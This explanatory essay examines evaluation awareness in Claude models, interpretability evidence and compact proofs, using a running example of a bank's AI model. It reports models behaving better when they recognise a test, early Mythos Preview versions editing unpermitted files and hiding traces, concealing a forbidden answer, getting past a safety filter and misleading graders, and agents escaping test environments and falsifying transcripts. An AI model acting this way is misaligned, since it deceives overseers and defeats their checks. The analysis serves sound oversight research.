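Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, internal or stated, that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model said it suspected a test, or refused because of that suspicion, in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor.

Outside testers noticed the same thing in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it commented on being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when asked directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 performed much like its predecessors, so it may have mentioned being tested more often without being better at detecting tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in its tasks but could not rule out that evaluation awareness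 was part of the reason.

Anthropic's researchers then compared an early version of the model with the final one and listed the internal features whose activity had grown most on tests for misbehaviour. These included features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. On one set of tests, the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, so the increase there could not have come from the model's written remarks about being tested.

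To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 patterns one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. They derived the other four from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for the same sentence with "fictional" in place of "real". As a control, they suppressed ten randomly chosen features by the same amount.

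| Test set | Stated awareness, no suppression | Misaligned actions, no suppression | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a tempting opportunity to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the pattern |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing the random features had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned them and never produced a misaligned action, which is good evidence that the misbehaviour wasn't simply caused by disturbing the model. Without any suppression, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, so even the worst result for Sonnet 4.5 was slightly better than its predecessor's normal behaviour.

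The effects also appeared in longer audits. In one, the model managed a mine and learned that its runoff was contaminating villages' water. Normally, the model identified the situation as a test and declined to take part. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it continued production and called the health effects a manageable trade-off. In general, the model went along with harmful instructions more often but did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

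Anthropic could not rule out that some patterns mixed test recognition with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing them weakened both. Even if the patterns captured only test recognition, the model may not have been scheming, because noticing a test might simply prompt it to apply its principles. The patterns also predicted normal behaviour poorly. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version, the four main features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance once responses that mentioned a test were excluded.

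Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial-looking prompts seems quite likely to apply to a feature labelled "machine-generated text". But a model that behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial is still a problem for anyone relying on artificial tests, even if it has no concept of being tested.

### Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic used an early form of natural language autoencoder to measure Mythos Preview's unstated awareness of being tested. Researchers removed scenarios that mentioned testing, then applied the autoencoder just before each reply. About 83% of replies showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, usually without the model saying so. About 29% of conversations contained unstated awareness.

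Anthropic ran the same measurement on 465 transcripts of real coding work by its staff. Only seven of about 2,700 replies (roughly 0.3%) appeared to show unstated awareness of being tested. This suggests the method doesn't find test awareness everywhere, although Anthropic warns that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the English descriptions.

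In one conversation that both methods flagged, the model played an assistant for a fictional credit union. The simulated customer asked about account beneficiaries in a way that hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model gently offered crisis line details. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a real person in distress, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a safety test. The response was good, and the finding doesn't show that a real customer would have received a worse one, but the credit union can be less sure that a real customer would be treated as well.

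Researchers also repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using patterns for recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The controls came from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppression increased misbehaviour modestly, mostly by making the model help people with harmful requests. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it.

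Findings that later models recognise tests have become more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares recent results from a newer method, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview came from a different method, so it isn't directly comparable.

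These figures don't show how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of either. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be in a related model. In a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This is behavioural evidence from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate how often it cheats by a factor of nearly five.

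### Why evaluation awareness mainly weakens clean tests

Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour, since an honest assistant may well notice that a customer's story is implausible. But a dangerous assistant might also behave well once it has noticed. Evaluation awareness is therefore mainly a reason to trust clean test results less.

Suppose that a dangerous version of the bank's assistant would mislead customers in 1% of conversations, but never in one that it recognises as a test. The auditors hold 300 test conversations and see no failure. If the assistant recognises a share $a$ of them, a dangerous version passes with probability

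$$0.99^{300(1-a)}$$

Starting from a 10% chance of danger, and assuming that a safe assistant always passes, the results are:

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a dangerous assistant passes | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 43% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 74% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The bank's estimate never rises above its initial 10%, however many tests the assistant recognises, because at worst the tests provide no information.

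The overall share may also understate how much value the tests lose. Mythos Preview showed particularly high rates of unstated awareness in scenarios about its own shutdown, high-stakes work with a lot of autonomy, and discovering wrongdoing. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on these scenarios, but they are where auditors most need to see natural behaviour.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the model had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit. But evidence from the model's internals connected evaluation awareness to a choice in 36% of its audit transcripts. The scores are still reassuring, but less so than if the model had rarely recognised the audit.

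Suppression experiments can provide evidence about behaviour. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal patterns linked to recognising tests raised its rate of misaligned actions from 0% to 8–9%, which is some evidence that its good behaviour depended partly on that recognition. This rate does not estimate how often the deployed model would misbehave, because nobody suppresses these patterns in deployment.

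Suppression may change little, as it did for deception in Mythos Preview, but Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misbehaviour hidden during tests. It cites earlier published work to support the general approach, but nobody had shown that the approach works in Anthropic's own setting. Researchers also did not use suppression in the most realistic audits, where the model worked with real tools.

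This uncertainty greatly affects how much a clean result should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank's assistant behaves well only in tests, and suppression reveals no misbehaviour. If the method exposes 80% of such models and never makes a sound model misbehave, the chance falls to 2.2%. If it exposes only 20%, the chance falls to 8.2%. Researchers could estimate the method's detection rate by training test models to misbehave only when they take a situation to be real, then counting how many the method exposes.

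Anthropic relies more heavily on monitoring the model's real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. For Sonnet 4.5, it also argued that the model behaved similarly in tests and in pilot use, and that the model never mentioned a test in many of the less obvious test scenarios. Those are good reasons not to discard the clean results. But ordinary work rarely includes the extreme situations that auditors invent, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

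### The cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview

In another case, the behaviour itself was alarming. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic puts the rate of this behaviour during internal testing below 0.001% of interactions, and its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Researchers examined the activations in two of these incidents.

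In one case, the model edited files it did not have permission to edit and then removed traces of what it had done. It left a comment saying the removal would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active during this stage, and an English description of the activations included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". This internal evidence was important because the visible text could plausibly be read as honest tidying up.

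In the other case, the model had instructions not to read certain records containing the answer to its task. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer by accident. The model submitted that answer without disclosing its source, and reported a wider margin of error so that the answer would not look suspicious. It wrote this reasoning out, so a reader could recognise the concealment without looking inside the model. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were also active, but they mostly confirmed what the text already showed.

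The more useful internal evidence is that no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident. Later, when it described its actions as unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But the search does seem to have been accidental, so the features may have been responding to text that sounds like an excuse, or to the model's later decision to use the answer.

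The researchers noticed both transcripts because they contained a cover-up, so the transcripts can't show how often the same features are active during honest work. To find out, researchers could give the model permission to make the same edits, ask it to clean up afterwards, and measure the features again. If the features were just as active, they would be tracking the kind of action rather than an awareness of wrongdoing. The English descriptions need similar care because they can contain invented details.

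Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the summary near the front of its document than in its detailed analysis. The summary describes three cover-ups and concludes that the internal evidence indicates these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". In the third, the model tried to get past a safety filter. The detailed analysis of what appears to be the same incident reports active features for secrecy and policy violation, but also English descriptions in which the model treats its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features show the model was tracking that it was circumventing a check, but don't show that it thought this was wrong. Likewise, in the search for credentials, neither method gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong.

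The cases were extremely rare and came from early versions, and the evidence for awareness varied from case to case. Two selected transcripts also cannot establish that lies can be detected reliably, so summarizing the findings as "Claude knows when it is lying" would overstate them.

Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version. This is encouraging, but such rare behaviour is hard to rule out. Even with a monitor that never missed a cover-up, Anthropic would need about three million representative transcripts without one to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in a million.

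### Whether alarming findings should reassure

Such disclosures offer some reassurance because they show that the tools work. As the earlier example of a confirmed flaw showed, a successful detection should make the bank trust its audit more, so a clean audit of a *different* model becomes stronger evidence. They offer much less reassurance about the model in which the auditors found the flaw.

In that example, because of the detection, a clean audit lowered a 10% chance of danger to 6.5% instead of 7.7%. The same figures would apply to a clean search of the assistant for a second, separate flaw, if the chance of such a flaw were still 10%.

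But finding one flaw also gives reason to expect others, because whatever went wrong in training may have had more than one effect. If the discovery raises the chance of a second flaw from 10% to 20%, a clean search lowers it only to 13.5%, well above the original 7.7%. Even an increase to about 12% would cancel the benefit of trusting the audit more.

The argument also assumes that interpretability tools found the problem, which is only partly true of Mythos Preview. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours running about a dozen checks, including an audit with evaluation awareness suppressed. The checks found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and the company went ahead. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, through monitored internal use. In the two cover-ups, interpretability helped explain transcripts that had already attracted attention, which is useful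 but doesn't show that the tools would have found the cover-ups on their own.

Later in 2026, Anthropic similarly admitted in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

Some findings from training support the argument better. In one episode, Anthropic asked the model to complete a task without using certain tools. The model used one anyway and left a marker in its work stating that it had not. English descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to misleading an automated checker, although its written reasoning never mentioned one. In another episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. Descriptions at about 10% of the positions in the transcript referred to how a grader would judge the work, though the model again wrote nothing about grading.

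One tool found awareness of a grader in the file-deletion episode, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. Researchers did not test whether the hidden thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

The strongest support comes from the large-scale monitoring during training, because the features selected the transcripts before people read them. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that this monitoring revealed. These successes show that the tools can find problems on their own, but not how many they missed. The bank would need to know that before taking comfort from the problems they caught.

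## From explaining a behaviour to guaranteeing it

Suppose the bank's auditors have correctly found that the assistant quotes fees by copying them from the customer's account record, and have confirmed this by intervening in 200 conversations. Their explanation covers those conversations and, less certainly, others like them. A guarantee would cover every case in a stated class, such as every question about a fee from a customer whose record contains that fee. A single conversation in that class where the assistant got the fee from somewhere else would refute the guarantee, but the explanation might still be right about the others.

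### What testing alone can establish

Without an explanation, the bank can only count failures. If 3,000 independent test conversations produce no failures, the same $3/n$ rule as before gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about one in 1,000, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million conversations. At a rate of one in 1,000, a test of that size would produce no failures only about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$).

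Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take about 30 million clean conversations. Even at that rate, a service handling a million conversations a day would fail about once every ten days. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make improbable outputs eventually certain, and that probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ are too small to estimate by simple sampling. When the probability is far below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the result then looks the same whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

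Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare event with fewer samples by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. They estimate how often replies are slightly bad, then how often slightly bad replies are worse, and so on. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the rare event has a probability of one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step roughly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports such estimates for ten open models. The estimates closely matched direct sampling wherever the researchers ran both, but the paper does not claim they are accurate for much rarer behaviour. The approach works best when failures come on gradually. A backdoor triggered only by one exact phrase may leave no trace in the replies to similar phrases.

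### Compact proofs

Someone who knows how a model computes its answers may be able to guarantee how well it performs without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind large language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that determines which parts of the input to draw on. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so the researchers could check them all, and they found that the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

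The networks solve the task in two steps. The attention head first gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so a 40 gets about 40 times as much weight as a 37. It then copies whatever it attends to most into the output.

To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and proved that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The explanation guides the program's design, but the proof doesn't assume the explanation is true. If the explanation is wrong, the program may return a number too low to be useful, but it can't overstate the network's accuracy. This is a big advantage over the other uses of explanations in safety work, where a false explanation can create false confidence.

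The program has less to check because it groups inputs. Because of how attention combines its inputs, a network that is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers must also be right on the more varied lists related to them. The program therefore checks only the simpler lists. The explanation also shows that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the program can assume the worst order instead of trying each one.

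| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to group the simpler lists | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Checking only the simpler lists cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. This reduction in work would matter much more on longer inputs, because a list of ten numbers has about $10^{18}$ possible values, too many to try.

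Shorter proofs gave weaker results because they replaced parts of the network with approximations and had to allow for the worst effect of anything the approximations left out. With some crude approximations, the proved accuracy fell to 0.0003%, although the networks had not changed. Among proofs of the same type, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

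### Why unexplained noise weakens the bound

Suppose an explanation accounts for nearly all of what a network does, but 100 components each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01 to the final score. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about 0.1. But to prove the network is right, researchers must allow for all 100 errors being at their maximum with the same sign, which gives a total of 1. If the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the next-best answer, the proof fails even though the network will almost always be right.

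Depth makes this much worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error at layer $l$ by

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

where $K$ is the most that a layer can magnify an existing error and $\delta$ is the new error that the layer adds. If $K$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, which is 4,100 times the error from a single layer.

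Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a one-layer model. The product of four matrices (tables of weights) determines the model's attention, and a single simple pattern accounts for almost all of that product. Approximating the product directly caused little error. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, even excellent explanations of large models may not lead to short proofs.

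### Three accounts of the same networks

A proof can expose gaps in an explanation that other tests miss, as the small networks that learned group operations show. The first two explanations of these networks turned out to be incomplete. One such operation takes any two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and does one after the other. Researchers train a network with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and output the result. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

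In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and choose the answer whose matrix best matches the product. They supported this by removing parts of the networks and observing the effect. They wrote that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that networks learn for this task.

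Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron deals with a particular set of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. If the combined rearrangement is outside that set, the neuron raises the scores of answers that are also outside the set. Together, many such neurons single out the right answer.

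Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The first did not explain how the network multiplies the matrices, and a network could fit the second and still give wrong answers. They found that the neurons form teams. Each team is built around a small set of points that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points. The resulting symmetry makes the team handle all 14,400 questions in essentially the same way.

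The researchers checked their explanation with a compact proof. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the margin between the correct answer's score and the next highest score. Because of the symmetry, it has to run the idealised network only once. For each pair of rearrangements, it then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this possible difference, the real network must be right on that pair.

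Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and ran the check on each. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair, but proved nothing for roughly half. On inspection, 45 of the networks did not match the explanation, for instance because a team lacked neurons for some pairs of points. A similar proof based on the second account gave a bound of 0% for every network.

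The researchers also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the second account, but on a network where that account could not be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have refuted it.

A network with a bound of 0% can still be accurate, and these networks answered practically every question correctly. The explanation can also still be true, because the program may have set the bound lower than necessary. A successful proof guarantees the result for the inputs it covers, but a failed one should barely change anyone's estimate of how well the network performs. If the bank's auditors tried and failed to prove something about the assistant, the bank would have little reason for alarm.

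### The largest models so far

Gross and colleagues designed their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how researchers could instead generate proofs from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to describe many layers. The method was tried on a language model that writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The resulting bounds were meaningful for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model.

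Other researchers prove narrower claims with verifiers, programs that calculate the range of outputs a network can produce from a range of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier on small image classifiers. They first found circuits by the usual method of testing on samples, then checked whether each circuit matched the full network for every slight change to the images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. When they used the verifier during the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger, but each search took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

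In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified claims about which word an attention head attends to most when the numbers representing the input change slightly. They scaled the method up to GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters. There they certified 41.1% of cases, at about 45 minutes per example, although a direct search found no counterexample in 90.9% of cases. For deeper layers, they estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety margin, so those results are not fully proven.

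Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the smaller GPT-2 as detecting repeated words. A re-examination on 60 suitable prompts found that one head attended to the expected word every time and the other did so 36 times. Under a very small disturbance, the first head's behaviour was certifiable on all 60 prompts and the second's on only one. The published finding concerns the pair together, so it was certifiable on only one prompt. The disturbances were also much smaller than the change from one word to another, so even a successful certificate doesn't cover a customer who rephrases the question.

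In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a whole circuit in a network the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani proved that it chooses correctly on 1,280 listed prompts and that small internal disturbances don't change its choice. To make this possible, Somani altered the network's basic components and replaced some attention heads with short, readable programs, so the proof applies to the rebuilt network. Somani also recorded a counterexample outside the listed prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit included all 144 attention heads.

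Verifiers can't yet check a larger model in full, but they can check it one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) did this for GPT-2 and for open models with a billion parameters or more. They proved limits on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the original activations when synonyms replace words in the input. In GPT-2 the error grew in later layers, arguably until the features there no longer supported a meaningful interpretation.

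The bank's assistant is far larger than any of these networks, and its task is much harder to define. Researchers can prove that a network outputs the largest of four numbers because "largest" has an exact meaning. They could define "quotes the fee in the account record" almost as exactly, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not mislead the customer".

### What changes between study and deployment

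Suppose the auditors did prove that the assistant quotes fees correctly for every question in a large, well-defined class. The proof would apply only to the model's current weights and to that class of questions. After deployment, the weights may be updated, and users may ask questions outside the class.

Customers will write things that nobody anticipated. Ladner and Althoff measured how much an explanation changes when the input is reworded, using five open models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, using the same measure of overlap that Méloux and colleagues used for circuits. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap from 1 to between 0.37 and 0.79 on average, depending on the model and the tool. Rephrasing the sentence with a language model reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, a request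 about growing a pathogen activated features for disease, but after a small change of wording the most active features concerned workplace culture. A monitor that relied on the disease features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21% of the single-synonym swaps, so its features should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff also retrained a sparse autoencoder to track GPT-2 more reliably, which cut the proved limit on the autoencoder's error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to survive every rewording in the set they considered.

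The supplier will also keep training the model, which can invalidate an explanation without visibly changing the model's behaviour. Somani showed this in a network with about 8,000 parameters by replacing attention heads with readable programs and then training the network to recover its performance. The network recovered by routing the computation around the programs. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced heads matter, the mechanism moved to a different head, and tests of the outputs would have missed both changes.

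Retraining from scratch carries a similar risk. The best explanation fitted only 55 of the 100 networks in the group-operation study, even though the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The risk may be smaller for simpler tasks, since all 151 networks that picked the largest number worked in much the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of safety evaluation, records each mechanistic result with the saved versions of the model tested. The bank should do the same, and ask the auditors to repeat their key interventions after every update.

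Tools and memory also weaken a guarantee. A search result or a saved note reaches the model as input, so a proof about customers' questions doesn't cover it. With memory, the assistant also writes some of its own future inputs, so a small mistake in one session can put it in a situation days later that no test included. Anthropic's audit, which wasn't a proof, missed a test model that introduced bugs only after several sessions with the same memory file. Small risks also add up over long tasks. If each step has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failure, a task with 100 steps fails about 9.5% of the time.

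The case for interacting agents rests mostly on argument. For example, one agent might correctly report a monthly fee of 12 to a second agent that correctly adds up the annual fees it receives. Each does what its designers proved it would do, but the customer gets the wrong total because the second agent treats the monthly fee as annual. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes a related point about the parts of a single model. No single neuron can be deceptive, but checking neurons one by one would not rule out deception, because deception arises from how they interact. A guarantee about a group of agents would likewise have to cover the messages they can send one another.

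### Whether safety requires proof

Engineers can reply that this standard is far too high. When they build a bridge, they test steel samples, calculate the loads, add a safety margin, inspect the bridge regularly and accept a small remaining risk that it will fall. Banks also employ people whose honesty nobody can prove, and they manage the risk with limits, records and second signatures. Regulators who demanded proof would rule out every useful language model, including ones that make fewer mistakes than the staff they assist.

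A bank can reasonably deploy an assistant without a proof, but it can't generalise from a few tests as safely as bridge engineers can. Engineers can rely on physics to connect the tested cases to the untested ones, so they know that a sound beam that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39. Language models have no equally dependable rule, as GPT-2's response to synonyms shows. Fraudsters also look for the weakest point in an inspection, and a capable model might too, a problem engineers rarely face with mechanical parts.

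An explanation of how a model works can reduce the testing needed to support a safety claim. Suppose the auditors find that the assistant copies fees directly from the record except for joint accounts, where it has to combine two records. Joint accounts make up 1% of conversations. If 3,000 test conversations about joint accounts produce no failures, the failure rate for those accounts is at most about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the explanation is right that the other conversations are safe, the overall failure rate is at most about one in 100,000. Random testing would need about 300,000 conversations with no failures to support the same claim.

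The extra confidence depends entirely on the explanation being true. If the assistant sometimes misquotes fees for ordinary accounts too, the 3,000 tests provide no evidence about 99% of its work. The bank should therefore also run 3,000 random tests, which support an error-rate limit of one in 1,000 whether or not the explanation is true.

ARC is pursuing a middle ground between testing and proof. Its researchers try to estimate how often a network will fail from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. They assume that errors and coincidences are unrelated unless they know of a reason to think otherwise. This avoids the excessive pessimism of compact proofs but gives up certainty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can work for simple networks with random weights. With four hidden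 layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

Trained models are harder because training creates structure that the method has to take into account. ARC's researchers write in their post that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. They also need a description of the inputs a deployed model will receive, which they can get only by observing real use. If these problems can be solved, the bank could estimate the likelihood of failures too rare to appear in any test, but it still wouldn't have a guarantee.

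The bank can already get a guarantee about something simpler than the model. It can put a short conventional program between the assistant and the customer that compares every fee in a reply with the account record and blocks any mismatch. Engineers can verify such a program with established methods. As long as every reply passes through it, the guarantee still holds when the model is retrained, given new tools or asked strange questions. But the guarantee covers only fees that the program can recognise. The program would not block a reply that mentions no figure but wrongly tells a customer there is nothing to pay.

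## Which findings get published

So far the bank has seen every result its auditors produced. But most people learn about a model's internals from findings that somebody chose to publish. That choice changes how strong a finding is as evidence, even if everything in it is true.

### One reassuring result out of ten

Suppose an analysis gives a reassuring result with probability 0.8 if the bank's assistant is safe and 0.2 if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a reassuring result lowers the bank's 10% chance of danger to 2.7%. Now suppose the supplier runs ten independent analyses of this kind, publishes one that reassures and keeps quiet about the other nine. All the bank has learned is that at least one of the ten came out well, and the ratio for that is

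$$\frac{1-0.2^{10}}{1-0.8^{10}} \approx \frac{1.000}{0.893} \approx 1.1$$

Even if the assistant were dangerous, the supplier would have found something reassuring to publish 89% of the time, so the chance of danger falls only to 9.0%.

| Analyses run | Likelihood ratio of one published reassuring result | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.2% |
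| 5 | 1.5 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 9.0% |

The published analysis could be word for word the same in every row, so the bank can't work out which row applies by reading it more carefully. If the bank thinks the supplier is equally likely to have run one analysis or ten, its estimate should fall to 6.3%.

The unpublished results can matter more than the published one. If the bank saw all ten results, each reassuring one would multiply the odds of safety by 4 and each worrying one would divide them by 4. Three reassuring results and seven worrying ones would raise the chance of danger to 97%, yet the supplier could publish only one of the reassuring results without stating anything false.

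Published findings can be selective even when no supplier is dishonest. If ten research groups each run one analysis, and only those with a clean result think it worth writing up, a reader of one of those papers is in much the same position as if a single supplier had run all ten analyses and reported only the clean results.

### Where selection happens

Which findings get published depends first on which behaviours researchers study. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in the 91-page report on the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts,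 and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

Immature tools are probably part of the reason too. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Published findings therefore lean towards behaviour that is easy to analyse, such as naming a state capital. The bank shouldn't assume these findings are typical of an assistant working through a long complaint with several tools.

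Researchers then choose which examples to show. In 2019, Chris Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in an image model that appeared to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. This circuit introduced superposition to the field. It was the only such circuit they showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw. Cammarata now thinks they misread it and knows of no other published example.

Researchers also choose how to score their tools. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that almost all papers on sparse autoencoders reported lost performance on a scale that made the loss look small. Bushnaq estimated that inserting an autoencoder at one layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that converting lost performance into computing power is hard to do accurately,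 but agreed with the basic point.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an autoencoder that summarises a whole turn of conversation instead of a single token. A judge model preferred its features to ordinary ones as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Anthropic published both results. Either one alone would have been accurate but would have misled readers about how the two kinds of features compare.

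Some failures never become papers, or are reported where few people notice them. In an online discussion, one participant recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes classify well but mostly pick up accidental patterns in the data, and that the directions they find are useless for steering a model. The finding appeared only as one figure in a larger paper.

Companies control what outsiders can check. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly to early access to new models and private training data. Outsiders can't count the transcripts that such a team looked at and set aside, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies to a published finding. This isn't evidence that Anthropic hides bad results.

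Journalists then choose which public research to cover. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took an interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. His interest makes the research newsworthy, but it is weak evidence that the research is right.

### Selection towards alarm

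People can also have reasons to prefer bad news. A safety group can write a paper about deception it finds, but may have nothing to publish if it finds nothing unusual. With the same figures as before, one alarming result from a single analysis would raise the bank's estimate of danger from 10% to 31%. If somebody picked the alarming result out of ten analyses, the estimate should rise only to 11%.

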